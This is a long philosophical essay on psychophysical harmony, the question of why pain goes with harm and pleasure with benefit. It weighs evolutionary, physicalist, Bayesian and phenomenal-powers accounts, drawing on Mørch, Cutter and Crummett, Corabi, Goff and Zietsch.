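Suppose interactionism were true but the psychophysical laws were reversed, so that pleasure made animals withdraw and pain drew them closer. Animals that enjoyed burns would have escaped from fires, and their descendants would find fire pleasant and run from it. They would also find food painful and eat it eagerly, and they would survive as well as we do. Selection can explain why burns produce whichever feeling makes animals withdraw, but not why that feeling is pain.

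### The same assumption in three theories

The objection also applies to physicalism, even though an identity theorist does not need laws by which feelings move the body. Suppose physiologists find one brain state, W, that makes animals withdraw from whatever produced it, and another, P, that makes them pursue whatever produced it. Selection will favour animals in which burns produce W and food produces P, and biologists can explain this without mentioning feelings. The identity theorist adds that W is pain and P is pleasure. But someone could know exactly how W works and still be unable to deduce that it hurts. Robinson argues that, as far as we can tell from physiology, the state that makes us pursue things might have turned out to be pain, in which case we would seek out painful things and be fitter for doing so.

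Epiphenomenalists are in the same position, except that they say W causes pain rather than that W is pain.

| Theory | Assumption on which burns hurt | Reversed assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Epiphenomenalism | W causes pain and P causes pleasure | W causes pleasure and P causes pain |
| Interactionism | Pain causes withdrawal and pleasure causes pursuit | Pleasure causes withdrawal and pain causes pursuit |
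| Identity theory | W is pain and P is pleasure | W is pleasure and P is pain |

Under every assumption in the table, selection produces animals that avoid fire and eat when hungry. Burns hurt only under the assumptions in the middle column, and none of the three theories gives a reason to prefer those assumptions over the others.

Under interactionism, feelings have physical effects, but the theory doesn't specify which, and a straight reversal is only one alternative to the actual ones. Cutter and Crummett illustrate this in *Psychophysical Harmony* with a machine that makes a loud noise just before it prints "LOUD" and a high-pitched noise just before it prints "HIGH". We might guess that the noises influence the printing, but that wouldn't explain why the words describe the noises, because the noises could have influenced the printing in countless other ways. Louder noises could have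 made the words longer, for instance.

James might keep a slight advantage over epiphenomenalists, who have to admit that pain could have accompanied brain activity that influences nothing, in which case pain would probably have occurred more or less at random. Interactionists can rule this out. But presumably little brain activity influences nothing at all, and interactionists can't rule out that pain might have had only a trivial effect, such as widening the pupils.

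Saad (2022) concludes in *Harmony in a panpsychist world* that the match between feelings and behaviour is not a special problem for epiphenomenalism. Epiphenomenalists can at least answer James with the argument from reversed links, which shows that their rivals can't explain the match either.

Robinson and Corabi disagree about how to describe the evidence. Corabi wants the description to be as precise as possible, specifying a certain kind of cut, the exact feeling it produces and the exact movement of the arm. Robinson objects that no theory of mind predicts anything so precise. Physicalism by itself, for example, is compatible with arsenic tasting delicious. James wanted to explain why harmful things generally feel bad, and Robinson seems right that the extra detail only obscures this. The argument from reversed links works with either description.

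### General theories and their specific versions

In *Purified by supervenience*, Corabi (2015) argues that probability theory can change how we handle James's evidence. Suppose, for example, that there are ten ways of pairing feelings with the states that control behaviour, all of which seem equally likely before we look, and only one gives the actual correlations. If physicalism is true, feelings are physical states of some kind, but that leaves all ten pairings open, so the actual one has a probability of 0.1. It has the same probability under interactionism and epiphenomenalism.

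Someone might start, as in an earlier example, by giving physicalism a probability of 70%, epiphenomenalism 20% and interactionism 10%. Each theory has ten versions, one for each pairing, so each version starts at 7% for physicalism, 2% for epiphenomenalism and 1% for interactionism. Learning that burns hurt and food pleases rules out nine versions of every theory. One version of each remains, and their probabilities are still in the ratio 7 to 2 to 1, so the evidence leaves the theories at 70%, 20% and 10%.

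A physicalist might object that nobody believes only that feelings are physical states of some kind, and that the theory to test is that pain is W and pleasure is P. This theory predicts the correlations with certainty, but its prior probability was 7%, a tenth of that of physicalism as a whole. Mørch points out that epiphenomenalists can make their theory just as specific by saying that W in particular causes pain.

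The evidence favours physicalism only if the actual pairing was more likely in advance under physicalism than under its rivals. If the pairing had a probability of 0.2 under physicalism and 0.1 under the other theories, the probability of physicalism would rise from 70% to about 82%, and that of epiphenomenalism would fall from 20% to about 12%. Physicalists therefore need a reason, independent of the correlations, to expect W to be painful.

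Mørch also objects that the specific versions must state a separate link for every correlation they explain, so they are no simpler than the facts, and that we can still ask why those links hold. Saad adds that a good explanation of a striking fact should not make it seem that the fact could easily have been otherwise. If a coin lands heads a thousand times in a row, we aren't satisfied to hear that it was fair, because a fair coin could easily have landed differently.

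The complaint about simplicity depends on how we count the correlations. Mørch counts two, one for pain and one for pleasure, so two links explain two facts. But burns, hunger, suffocation, nausea and many other harms all feel bad, and a single law that made every state like W unpleasant would cover them all. That would be simpler, although we could still ask why the law doesn't make those states pleasant instead.

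### How much of a coincidence is it?

No theory explains the match between feelings and fitness, and this matters more if the match is a large coincidence. A calculation can make the coincidence look enormous. Being burned, going hungry, losing a friend and eating a rich meal are examples of situations that harmed or helped our ancestors. If thirteen such situations could each independently have felt pleasant, unpleasant or neutral with equal probability, the chance that all the helpful ones would feel pleasant and all the harmful ones unpleasant is 1 in 3¹³, or 1 in 1,594,323.

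This calculation treats the thirteen feelings as independent. They would not be independent if one law made every state that drives avoidance unpleasant and another made every state that drives pursuit pleasant. Only those two links would then have to be right by chance, and with three possible outcomes for each (pleasant, unpleasant or neutral), the odds would be 1 in 9. If one kind of state had to be pleasant and the other unpleasant, the odds would be 1 in 2. Adding more situations to the list would not change these odds, because the same two laws would cover them.

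There is some reason to expect only a few links between brain states and feelings, because people seem to weigh very different needs on a common scale. If one brain system does this, a law about that system could determine how dozens of situations feel. But other laws were possible, and Cutter and Crummett suggest that the simplest psychophysical law would give every physical state the same experience, such as a buzzing noise. They also find it odd that the laws should concern large patterns of brain activity, when other basic laws of nature concern things like particles.

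Nobody knows how to assign probabilities to these alternatives. We have never observed psychophysical laws being chosen, so calling them equally likely only expresses our ignorance. The answer also depends on how we divide up the possibilities. With three outcomes for each of two links, the chance of a match is about 11%. If we instead rate feelings in whole numbers from −10 (worst) to 10 (best), only one value in 21 is neutral, and the chance rises to about 23%. Mørch claims only that the correlations were more likely than not to turn out differently, which seems about as much as anyone can say. But even a one-in-ten coincidence is worth explaining if some theory can explain it.

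Mørch observes that creatures with mismatched feelings would have survived just as well, and would have suffered from the mismatch. So we can't dismiss the coincidence by saying that we would not be here to notice if things had been otherwise. Some people say this about the physical constants, but those have to fall within narrow ranges for life to exist.

Saad tries to make the match less surprising by appealing to panpsychism, the view that consciousness is found throughout nature. If most conscious things are not alive, most experiences probably have nothing to do with what their subjects do next, and animals are a rare exception, like the winner of a lottery with many tickets. Saad suggests that different simple laws might apply to rocks, stars and organisms, so at least one law would be likely to produce a good match.

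This shows at most that feelings were likely to suit behaviour somewhere. It does not explain why they suit ours, just as knowing how many lottery tickets were sold does not explain why a particular ticket won. And if only animals do things that a feeling could suit or fail to suit, including rocks and stars does not make a match more likely, because they could never have had one.

Schmid, in *The Problem of Psychonomic Harmony*, asks the more basic question of why the psychophysical laws fit the states of the universe well enough to produce any experience. The laws might have given feelings only to kinds of matter that never form, in which case nobody would have felt anything. A theory could answer this question without explaining why burns hurt.

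### Can physicalists just say that pain is that brain state?

Physicalists often reply that identities are necessary. If pain is W, it could not have been anything else, just as water could not have been anything other than H₂O, so the actual pairing always had a probability of 1. Corabi answers that an inference to the best explanation depends on what we could have expected before we knew the answer. The digits of pi are necessary too, but if you have never looked up the millionth digit, you should give each of the ten possibilities a probability of about 0.1. Learning the digit does not confirm the theory that the digits of pi are necessary. A dualist who thinks the psychophysical laws are necessary could make the same reply as the physicalist, so the reply gives physicalism no advantage.

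A better reply is that identities do not need explaining. Once we know that Mark Twain was Samuel Clemens, it makes no sense to ask why Twain was always in the same place as Clemens. If pain is W, it makes no sense to ask why pain always accompanies W. Cutter and Crummett are willing to grant this, and they agree that the identity would explain the match, but they deny that it makes physicalism any better at predicting the match.

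To show this, they construct a parody in which a dualist argues that pain is connected by law to W, that this connection guarantees the match, and that dualism therefore predicts the match with certainty. This argument obviously fails, because dualism says only that pain is connected by law to something or other. Physicalism likewise says only that pain is something or other physical. The reply about identities gives a point at which to stop asking for explanations, but we still have to discover which identity is true, partly from the correlations it is supposed to explain.

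Robinson also doubts that pain and W are like Twain and Clemens. Once we know enough about Twain's life, nothing about his being Clemens remains mysterious, but learning more about W doesn't seem to help us understand why it hurts. Many physicalists blame our concepts for this. Papineau holds that we can have the concept of how pain feels without knowing which physical state it picks out. That is why we can conceive of zombies even though, on his view, they are impossible. Polger and Sufka go further and use pain to argue that the gap between brain and experience may be bridgeable.

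Papineau's explanation may well be right, and it would answer Mørch's complaint that the identity leaves us with a further mystery. But it doesn't make the problem of prediction any easier, because if our concepts prevent us from working out which physical state is pain, physicalism gives us no reason to expect that state to be W.

Physicalists could make progress if the structure of a brain state showed how it felt. In the Chinese-language article *Physical Causal Closure, Russellian Panpsychism and Psychoneural Isomorphism*, Wang (2026) argues that experiences share the structure of the brain activity that accompanies them. For example, orange looks more like red than like green, and we might find the same pattern of similarities in the brain. Wang also argues that physicalism explains this shared structure better than Russellian panpsychism does. If an experience is brain activity, we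 would expect the two to have the same structure.

However, we may not be able to tell from structure alone which state is pain. If we swap the plus and minus signs on the scale from −10 to 10, the distances between feelings stay the same, so the reversed pairing fits the brain's structure just as well. The physicalist would have to find an asymmetry between pain and pleasure. Perhaps pains come in more varieties, or the worst pains are more intense than the best pleasures. If the brain states behind avoidance and pursuit differed in the same way, physicalism would favour the actual pairing over its reverse.

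Russellian monists, who connect experience with the inner nature of physical things, have a similar problem. Many combinations of inner natures could have produced the same behaviour. Cutter and Crummett quote the philosopher Adam Pautz, who asks why we won the "experiential lottery" and got a combination in which harm hurts and food pleases.

### When the match counts against physicalism

So far, the correlations have given us no reason to favour one theory over another. Cutter and Crummett argue that they count against physicalism if we also consider a rival theory that predicts them, namely that God designed the psychophysical laws so that feelings would suit behaviour.

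Cutter and Crummett compare the situation to visiting an island covered in boulders. You don't know whether anyone has been there before, and you are fairly sure that nobody could move such heavy stones. When you arrive, you find them in a neat circle, like Stonehenge. You should now think that people moved them, despite your earlier doubts. Functionalism resembles the belief that the boulders are immovable, because if pain is a certain functional state, not even God could have made it a different one. They conclude that the match between pain and harm, and between pleasure and food, should reduce our confidence in functionalism, even if we were fairly sure of it beforehand.

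The match supports the specific claim that pain is W, but evidence can support one version of a theory while making the theory as a whole less likely. If police find that a known strangler was at the scene of a death, it becomes less likely that the victim was poisoned, but more likely that the strangler poisoned the victim. Cutter and Crummett also concede that functionalism gains some support from the mere fact that pain regularly accompanies some functional state, since a functionalist would expect this whichever state it was.

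How much the match lowers the probability of physicalism depends on how surprising the match was. Suppose you give a 10% probability to a theory that predicts the actual pairing with certainty, and 90% to theories that make ten pairings equally likely. Seeing the actual pairing raises the first theory's probability to about 53%. If there were only two possible pairings, it would rise to only 18%. The same reasoning applies to any rival that predicts the pairing, whether or not it involves God, and the rival's starting probability matters as much as how well it predicts the pairing. Anyone can invent a theory that fits the evidence perfectly, so the rival needs to be believable on other grounds.

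### Is pain by definition what makes us avoid harm?

The philosopher Saul Kripke wrote that creating the nerve activity that scientists associate with pain would seem to leave God with more work to do to make it hurt. Analytic functionalists deny this because they think the word "pain" simply means a state defined by its causes and effects, including avoidance. If God made a creature with that state, it would already be in pain. On this view, pain goes with avoidance by definition, just as widows have by definition lost their husbands.

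This is the most complete answer a physicalist can give. It makes the reversed pairings contradictory, so the probability of the actual pairing is close to 1 and no coincidence remains. *A Comprehensive Critique of the Argument from Psychophysical Harmony* (Montesinos, Collier and Lawal, 2023) lists this kind of physicalism first among the views that avoid the problem. Cutter and Crummett simply assume that this kind of physicalism is false, so their argument has no force against someone who accepts it.

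Few philosophers accept that pain is linked to avoidance by definition. Mørch argues that if it were, people who understood the word "pain" should not find the link puzzling. This is not decisive, because definitions can have surprising consequences. Many people who understand decimals doubt that 0.999… equals 1. A stronger objection is that we seem to learn what pain is partly by feeling it, and can then ask whether a creature that winces and withdraws feels the same thing. If that is a real question, the definition is incomplete. Illusionists would say that it omits nothing, because pain never had the further quality the question is about.

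Epiphenomenalists can also appeal to definitions. The encyclopedia entry *Epiphenomenalism* distinguishes the brain's sensory systems from its reward system, which makes animals repeat or avoid whatever activated it. It suggests that "pleasure" refers to whatever conscious effect comes from the reward-system activity that makes animals continue or repeat what they are doing. Selection would ensure that useful things set off this activity, so they would be pleasant by definition.

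But this definition settles only what to call the feeling. Suppose, under different laws, the reward system had produced the feeling we now get from a burn. People would have called it "pleasure" and gone on eating, but we can still ask whether their meals would have been awful. That question is about the feeling itself, and if the answer is yes, the definition doesn't explain why our own reward systems produce a nice one.

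A more limited definition might be easier to accept. According to attitudinal theories, a sensation is unpleasant only because the person dislikes it. People with pain asymbolia, who notice pain but do not mind it, seem to fit this idea. If disliking something partly consists in being disposed to avoid it, no creature could pursue everything it found unpleasant. A physicalist would have to define only the attitude of dislike by its causes and effects, rather than the whole of experience, and functional definitions of attitudes are much less controversial than those of feelings.

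Cutter and Crummett object that dislike could be a feeling or a disposition to behave. If it is a feeling, we can ask why that feeling goes with avoidance, so the original question remains. If it is a disposition, then whether an experience is bad depends on its connections with the body. Against this, they ask us to imagine a mind that has no body but has exactly the same experience as someone being tortured. It cannot flinch or run away, but its experience seems just as bad.

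A functionalist will doubt that a mind without a body or brain could have a torture victim's experience, and the example does little to persuade anyone who shares that doubt. A more ordinary objection is that attitudinal theories seem to reverse the order of explanation. People with toothache say they want it to stop because it hurts. If wanting it to stop made it unpleasant, its unpleasantness could not be their reason for wanting it to stop.

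## Do pain and pleasure act through how they feel?

Hedda Hassel Mørch thinks that people with toothache are literally correct when they say they want it to stop because it hurts. Mørch defends the phenomenal powers view, which holds that an experience produces its effects because of how it feels. Pain makes people try to get rid of it because it feels bad, and pleasure makes them try to keep it or get more of it because it feels good.

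If Mørch is right, she can explain why the feeling that makes animals withdraw should be pain, which James left unexplained. On her view, it has to be something like pain, because a feeling that bad could not attract anyone by its own nature.

The view allows for people who put up with pain. Someone may endure the sting of cleaning a wound to avoid an infection, or accept a painful punishment because they think they deserve it. Pain makes us try to avoid it only when no other motive interferes. In *Phenomenal Powers*, Mørch compares this to dropping a metal object, which will fall unless there is a strong magnet above it. The attempt to avoid pain also doesn't have to succeed. A handcuffed prisoner may be unable to move away from a hot pipe, but the pain still makes them try.

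### What makes a cause produce its effect?

According to the regularity theory of causation, which goes back to Hume, "pain causes withdrawal" means roughly that withdrawal regularly follows pain. On this view, nothing about the pain makes the withdrawal happen, and the pattern could have been different. Other philosophers think a law of nature makes withdrawal follow pain. They take the law to be separate from the pain, so under a different law the same pain might have made people lean into a fire. On both theories, it is easy to imagine pain and pleasure with their effects reversed.

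Mørch thinks instead that the pain itself has the power to produce the effect. Some philosophers who believe in powers say that a property is nothing more than its powers. Electric charge, for example, might just be the tendency to repel things with the same charge and attract things with the opposite one. A particle that didn't behave this way would then lack charge, but only by definition. Mørch identifies pain by how it feels rather than by what it does, and she regards the attempt to escape as a separate event that the feeling causes.

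Hume denied that anyone had ever observed a power of this kind. You can watch one billiard ball hit another and still imagine the second ball staying where it is. He challenged anyone who disagreed to name an object in which they had found such a power, and Mørch answers with pain and pleasure.

### Maya's first pain

Mørch's main thought experiment is about Maya, who has been unable to feel pain since birth and has grown up in isolation. Maya knows that pain is an experience accompanying some states of the body, but not that people avoid it. One day she becomes able to feel pain, steps on a nail and has an intense, sharp pain. Mørch thinks Maya could tell immediately that she and everyone else will always try to avoid this feeling, unless they have some other motive. She wouldn't have to step on more nails or watch other people do so.

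In another version, Maya is fascinated by experience and touches a live electric wire to find out what pain is like. Her curiosity keeps her hand on the wire until the current stops. Although she has never tried to escape pain, Mørch thinks she would know that she would have let go if she had been less curious. If Maya became hungry at the moment the pain began, she would know without further trials that the pain, not the hunger, caused her effort to escape. We usually need further trials to work out which event caused which in an unfamiliar chemical reaction.

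Mørch's claim applies only if pain acts purely through how it feels. In that case, she finds it inconceivable that pain could make people pursue it. She agrees that we can imagine people regularly pursuing pain if causation is only regularity or depends on external laws. The condition doesn't assume what she wants to prove, because even if billiard balls also act through their own nature, you could not tell from the look of a ball that it would set another one moving.

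She also suggests that a perfect reasoner could not conceive of pain without its effect, so the condition would be unnecessary. This is harder to believe, because most people seem to have no trouble imagining that pain has no effect.

### What the view would explain

If pain and pleasure act through how they feel, anyone who knows those feelings can predict that pain will make animals try to avoid things and pleasure will make them try to pursue things. Natural selection can then match pain to harms and pleasure to benefits, as Spencer thought it did.

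Physicalists and dualists can make the same prediction only by stating a separate link for each feeling, while Mørch relies on one principle that mentions no particular feeling. You might object that the principle predicts nothing until we add how pain and pleasure feel, so Mørch also needs two separate facts. She replies that everyone is already trying to explain these facts, so they don't count as extra assumptions.

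That seems fair, but her explanation also requires that people who try to do something usually succeed. It therefore uses two principles to explain two links, and is simpler than its rivals only if it covers other feelings too. Some fit well. For example, it is hard to imagine an emotion that felt just like love and for that reason made people attack each other. Colours are harder to explain, because seeing blue doesn't seem to make anyone do anything. Mørch suggests that red might be slightly exciting and blue slightly calming, but that stronger feelings mask these effects. Alternatively, colours might affect what we do only when we combine them with beliefs, such as the belief that red means danger. There is little evidence for either suggestion.

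The view also leaves fewer questions open. The links in the other theories still seem to need explaining, but Mørch answers the question of why pain repels people by pointing to how it feels. Asking why pain feels bad makes no sense, because a feeling that didn't feel bad wouldn't be pain in her sense. We can still ask why an injured foot produces this feeling and a meal doesn't, and natural selection can answer that, though the hard problem remains.

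### Room for feeling in a complete physics

Physics describes properties such as mass by what they do. An object with more mass, for example, resists a push more strongly. Mørch argues that we cannot fully describe pain this way. Once Maya has felt pain, she can work out what it makes people do. But if she had never felt it, she could learn everything it makes people do and still be unable to work out how it feels. So the feeling must be more than its effects. It also makes those effects understandable, which nothing in physics seems to do. If this is right, physics cannot tell us everything about the nature of pain, which is a problem for physicalism.

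A physicalist can reply, as with Helen Keller and red, that Maya has only gained a new way of thinking about a brain state. Mørch answers that a way of thinking that merely referred to the brain state would not let Maya predict anything. But perhaps thinking vividly about pain activates some of the brain's machinery for avoiding it. Maya's prediction would then come from that machinery, although it would seem to her to come from the feeling. This would save physicalism, but physicalists could no longer use Mørch's explanation of why burns hurt.

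If the feeling is non-physical and moves the body, the view leads to interactionism, which conflicts with the completeness of physics. Mørch tries to avoid this by combining her view with Russellian monism, which holds that physics tells us how things behave but not what they are like in themselves. In *Does Dispositionalism Entail Panpsychism?* she summarises a common argument that experience may be the inner nature of matter. According to this argument, most or all physical properties are tendencies to behave in certain ways, a tendency needs a basis in what the thing itself is like, and the only properties we know that could provide this basis are those of experience.

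On this view, physics describes how matter behaves but not what it is in itself, just as the rules of chess specify how a bishop moves but not what it is made of. The inner nature of matter is experience, or something simpler from which experience can arise. When an animal steps back from a fire, physics describes a series of events in its brain, each of which is enough to cause the next. Pain is the inner nature of some of these events, not an additional cause, so it can affect what the animal does without any gap in the chain of physical causes.

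Russellian monism by itself leaves open which inner nature goes with avoidance, just as the rules of chess leave open whether a bishop is made of wood or ivory. If Mørch is right, though, the inner nature of pain explains why it leads to avoidance, so exchanging pain for pleasure would change what the animal tried to do.

A serious drawback of this combination is that experience, or something like it, would probably have to exist in all matter. Hume objected to the suggestion that we get our idea of power from our own efforts, partly because we also attribute power to lifeless matter, which he thought couldn't feel anything. Mørch is willing to accept that matter has something like experience. But nobody knows how the simple experiences of particles could combine to make a toothache. If the particles are already enough to make someone go to the dentist, the toothache has to be nothing more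 than their combined experiences. Otherwise, the exclusion argument will apply to it again.

If experience was already present in all matter, natural selection could not have brought it into existence. Selection could still have favoured animals whose brains turned that experience into pain when something burned them.

### Can we trust our judgement about Maya?

Everyone who considers what Maya would predict has learned over years that pain goes with injury, and can't forget this just because Maya doesn't know it in the story. The nail also makes us think of a hole in the foot, so we may be recoiling from the injury rather than the feeling. We might also have evolved to expect, without any learning, that pain is something to avoid.

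Mørch points out that people take painkillers for headaches they know are harmless, so they must dislike something besides the thought of damage. She also argues that ordinary associations don't stop us from imagining the alternatives. For example, even young children seem to expect that objects can't affect each other at a distance, but we can easily imagine that they do. And if an association prevented us from separating pain and avoidance, it should also prevent us from imagining that pain and pursuit regularly occur together with no further connection between them, but she thinks we can imagine this.

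These are good replies to the claim that our judgement is a simple habit. They don't show that Maya's prediction would be as immediate as ours, since nobody has done the experiment. Something similar has happened, though. A 39-year-old woman who had never felt pain took naloxone, a drug that blocks opioids, and researchers then heated her skin with a laser. In The Independent's *Woman feels pain for the first time aged 39*, scientists said she "quite enjoyed" the mildly painful sensation.

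This is weaker evidence against Mørch than it first seems. Dalton Daily Citizen's *How a woman who never felt pain helped researchers* (2015) quotes the neurobiologist John Wood as saying he thought she enjoyed "the experiment", which could mean she enjoyed the novelty rather than the pain. The pain was mild, and we have Wood's impression of it instead of the woman's own description. She had also presumably learned from other people that pain is unpleasant, so she was not in Maya's position.

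The philosopher Philip Goff disagrees with Mørch on a more basic point. He can conceive of creatures that are drawn to pain because of pain's own nature. He admits that they seem absurd, but thinks this is because they would be deeply irrational. In his view, pain gives a creature a reason to avoid it, whether or not it causes the creature to do so.

Goff compares pain with colour. We can imagine someone who sees green where other people see red but behaves exactly as they do, and this doesn't seem absurd in the way that exchanging pleasure and pain does. Colour experiences presumably have as much causal power as pains, so if the absurdity came from causal power, exchanging colours should seem just as absurd.

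Mørch could reply that colours have little effect on what we try to do. She also suggests that we can imagine a world in which nothing is good or bad, so that pain gives nobody a reason to do anything. Even then, she thinks, it is no easier to imagine pain attracting people through how it feels. But Goff finds this easy to imagine anyway. Mørch's argument depends on its being inconceivable, and we can't easily be confident of that when a philosopher who has considered it carefully says he can conceive of it.

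Goff's alternative is that pain is one side of a larger property, whose other side is hidden from us. The whole property causes us to avoid things, and pain contributes only as part of that property. Pain would then have effects, but the hedonic correlations would be as puzzling as before, because we know nothing about the hidden side and can't rule out that it could have combined with pleasure instead to cause avoidance.

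### Pain people like and pain they do not mind

Some people bite the inside of their cheek because they like the slight pain, and they stop when it becomes strong enough to suggest they are damaging the skin. Psychologists call such behaviour benign masochism. If people sometimes seek pain just for how it feels, the phenomenal powers view seems false.

Drawing on work by the philosopher Ole Martin Moen, Mørch replies that masochists like only certain pains in certain settings and dislike other pains as much as anyone does. They may really want the excitement or sexual pleasure that comes with the pain. The pain may also release the body's own opioids, which can cause pleasure and dull the pain. These explanations are plausible for sexual masochism, but less so for people who bite their cheeks and say they like the pain itself.

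A better reply is that a sensation someone likes is not unpleasant, and so isn't what Mørch means by "pain". This reply would be empty if "unpleasant" only meant "what people avoid". Mørch therefore needs unpleasantness to be a feeling that we can identify without mentioning avoidance, and she cites pain asymbolia as evidence that it is.

People with asymbolia feel pain but do not mind it. If their pain felt the same as everyone else's, the way pain feels could not be what makes us avoid it. The philosopher Nikola Grahek argued in *Feeling Pain and Being in Pain* that it does not feel the same. He thought ordinary pain has two parts, a sensation and a feeling of unpleasantness, even though it seems to be a single feeling, and that people with asymbolia have only the sensation. He also discussed reports of the opposite condition, in which patients felt something unpleasant but could not describe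 it further. Mørch compares pain to flavour, which also seems to be a single experience until a cold removes the smell and leaves a dull taste.

If Grahek is right, asymbolia narrows the view but doesn't refute it. On the narrower view, the unpleasantness of a burn makes us try to avoid it, while the burning sensation may have no more power to make us act than the colour blue. Alternatively, unpleasantness may be a result of how the brain interprets a neutral sensation, rather than a separate feeling. Pressing a fingernail into your palm is hardly unpleasant, but you would probably be horrified to have the same sensation in your eyeball for no apparent reason. Mørch can reply that the second case includes fear, which is unpleasant in its own right.

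Some experienced meditators say that pain no longer makes them want to avoid it. Mørch suggests that meditation may change the pain, remove the fear of it or produce a bliss that outweighs it. Each explanation is reasonable, but having so many makes it hard to see what would refute her view. The clearest counterexample would be someone who felt the full unpleasantness of pain, had no competing motive and still had no inclination to avoid it. To find such a person, researchers would need to measure unpleasantness without relying on whether people wanted the pain to stop.

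### Could a surgeon reverse the effect?

The brain areas most active when someone feels pain are partly different from those active when the person starts to respond to it. In principle, a surgeon could reroute the connections between them so that pain made the patient seek more of it. If the pain still felt the same, the link between pain and avoidance would depend on wiring, not on how pain feels.

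Surgery on the connections between the brain's efforts and the muscles would not be a problem for Mørch, because the patient would still try to get away from the pain and would be horrified to see their hand moving towards its source. If the surgery were earlier in the pathway, she would have to say that it changed the patient's feeling. Perhaps unpleasantness depends on a whole circuit, including the connections that make the patient try to escape. Asymbolia provides a little support for this, because patients seem to lose both the unpleasantness and the wish to escape. But the same injury might damage two separate mechanisms.

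Pain also leads to different efforts in different situations. Someone with a burning hand may turn off the hot tap, while someone with a headache may take a pill, or give up after trying everything. So it can't be the nature of pain to cause any one of these efforts. Mørch accepts that people may need to believe they can avoid a pain before they try to. The belief doesn't replace the pain as a cause, just as oxygen doesn't replace the match as the cause of a fire. However, if pain needs the right beliefs, it might also need intact nerve connections, and then her view would be compatible with cases where cutting those connections stops pain from causing the effort. Only a patient whose pain felt exactly the same and produced the opposite effort would refute it.

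### From trying to moving

Cutter and Crummett grant in *Psychophysical Harmony* that it is at least difficult to imagine pain having completely different effects on the mind. But trying to avoid a pain, which is a mental effect, isn't the same as moving the body. They see nothing incoherent in a pain directly putting out a candle on the other side of the world, or making particles in the brain swerve in ways that don't help anyone avoid the pain.

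The gap matters because selection depends on what bodies do. If trying to move away from something always moved the body towards it, and trying to approach it moved the body away, selection would favour animals that enjoyed burns. The same would happen under the reversed laws that Robinson and Corabi used against James, but in this case the animals would live in constant frustration.

To rule this out, Mørch assumes that efforts tend to succeed, and she points out that the other theories don't explain why they do either. But the assumption affects how well her view predicts the hedonic correlations. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that the correlations have a probability of 1 in 9 on the other theories. If the phenomenal powers view starts with a probability of 10% and predicts the correlations with certainty, its probability rises to 50%. But if efforts were equally likely to produce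 the intended movement, the opposite movement or an irrelevant one, the view would give the correlations a probability of 1 in 3, and its own probability would rise to only 25%.

Mørch could recover the difference if efforts also act through what they are like. An effort to raise your arm is directed at your arm going up, and it hardly seems an accident that your arm usually goes up. Mørch suggests that we experience an effort's power only partly, because we are directly aware of the effort but not of the movement, whereas with pain we are directly aware of both the feeling and the effort it causes. This may be true, but it makes the argument for efforts weaker than the one for pain, which relied on pain's power being obvious to anyone who felt it.

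Wright (2024) defends James's argument in *Phenomenal Powers or a Power of the Self?*, but argues that Mørch's version works only if we add that the self has certain causal powers, and that a position of Saad's needs a similar addition. This fits how people usually talk. We say that Maya pulled her foot away because it hurt, not that the pain pulled it away. If the power to act belongs to Maya, she responds to the pain, and it is less puzzling that one kind of feeling can lead to so many different actions.

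But a self that can act might have pursued whatever felt bad. This is ruled out only if the way pain feels determines how the self responds, which is close to what Mørch already claimed. If Maya's self is just her living body, its powers may be entirely physical, and we still need to explain why bodies move away from what feels bad. If her self is something more than her body, it is hard to see how it could move her foot without violating the completeness of physics. And if pain protects crabs and bees in the same way, they must have selves too.

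## Could learning, natural purpose or design explain the match?

If Mørch is wrong, the way pain feels doesn't guarantee that it will drive animals away from harm, and the match between feelings and fitness still needs explaining. Zietsch (2024), in *Resolving the evolutionary paradox of consciousness*, rejects her view. He proposes that no sensation starts out pleasant or unpleasant, and that we come to take sensations as good or bad because of what accompanies them as we develop in early life.

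### How a sensation could become unpleasant

The proposal relies on associative learning. If a red light comes on whenever an animal receives an electric shock, the animal will start to avoid the light even when no shock follows. People likewise come to dislike things they repeatedly encounter with something bad. Zietsch thinks the sensation of pain is like the red light, except that we are aware of it directly and not through our eyes. When a baby's nervous system detects an injury, it pulls the body away, and a particular sensation accompanies this process. After several injuries, or perhaps only one, the baby interprets the sensation itself as bad and tries to avoid it. The sensations that accompany food and comfort become pleasant in the same way.

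Interpreting something as bad, in this sense, means treating it as something to avoid. The process is unconscious and need not feel unpleasant, since you can regard a virus as bad without feeling bad. But when you interpret one of your own sensations as bad, that sensation feels unpleasant. Similarly, a face can seem different once you recognise it, although your eyes receive the same image.

This explains why some sensations are more consistently pleasant or unpleasant than others. Pain nearly always accompanies injury, so it becomes firmly unpleasant. A fluttering stomach can come before a speech you haven't prepared or a date with someone you like, so it can feel bad or good. Colours accompany all sorts of things, so they remain mostly neutral. Mørch, by contrast, has to suppose that colours have weak or hidden effects.

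The proposal also has an odd consequence, which Zietsch partly accepts. He allows that the same injury might produce different sensations in different people. A burn might then give you the sensation that chocolate gives me, and each of us would have learned to treat our own sensation appropriately.

### Why notes have an order and colours do not

Zietsch applies the same idea to sounds and colours. Middle C has a wavelength of about 1.3 metres and the D above it about 1.2 metres. Anyone who hears a few simple notes can arrange them from low to high, which also puts them in order of wavelength. But people who have never learned about the spectrum can't usually put purple, red and green in order of wavelength by looking at them.

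We hear pitch as a scale but don't see colour as one, and this difference looks like an adaptation. Large animals and objects tend to make lower sounds than small ones, so hearing pitch as a scale is useful, while the wavelength of light provides no comparable information. Zietsch suggests instead that we learn the scale. Children hear that big things make low sounds, and they control the pitch of their own voices by changing how fast their vocal folds vibrate. They have no similar experience with colours, although they may learn to think of reds and yellows as warm because of fire and sunlight.

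However, a simpler explanation of the difference is that pitch might feel like a scale because of how the ear works, without any learning. The inner ear responds to different frequencies at different places along a membrane, in order from high to low, whereas the eye compares the responses of three kinds of colour-sensitive cell. To decide between these explanations, we would need to know whether babies hear notes as ordered before they have had much practice with their voices.

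### What makes the first threats bad?

An animal can learn that a light is bad only if something else, such as a shock, already counts as bad. If the shock had to feel bad first, the proposal would assume what it is meant to explain. Zietsch answers that natural selection determined which things first counted as bad. Animals that instinctively avoided food and approached predators left few descendants. Calling these first threats "bad" means only that the animal has an inborn tendency to avoid them. Honeybees, for example, instinctively avoid certain things and learn to avoid whatever accompanies them.

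Zietsch adds that even if pain drives animals away from threats, the body must already contain information about which things are threats, because something has to determine which things cause pain. Pain therefore can't give an animal information its body lacks. This seems right, but pain might still help the animal use that information, for instance by letting it compare an injury with its need for food.

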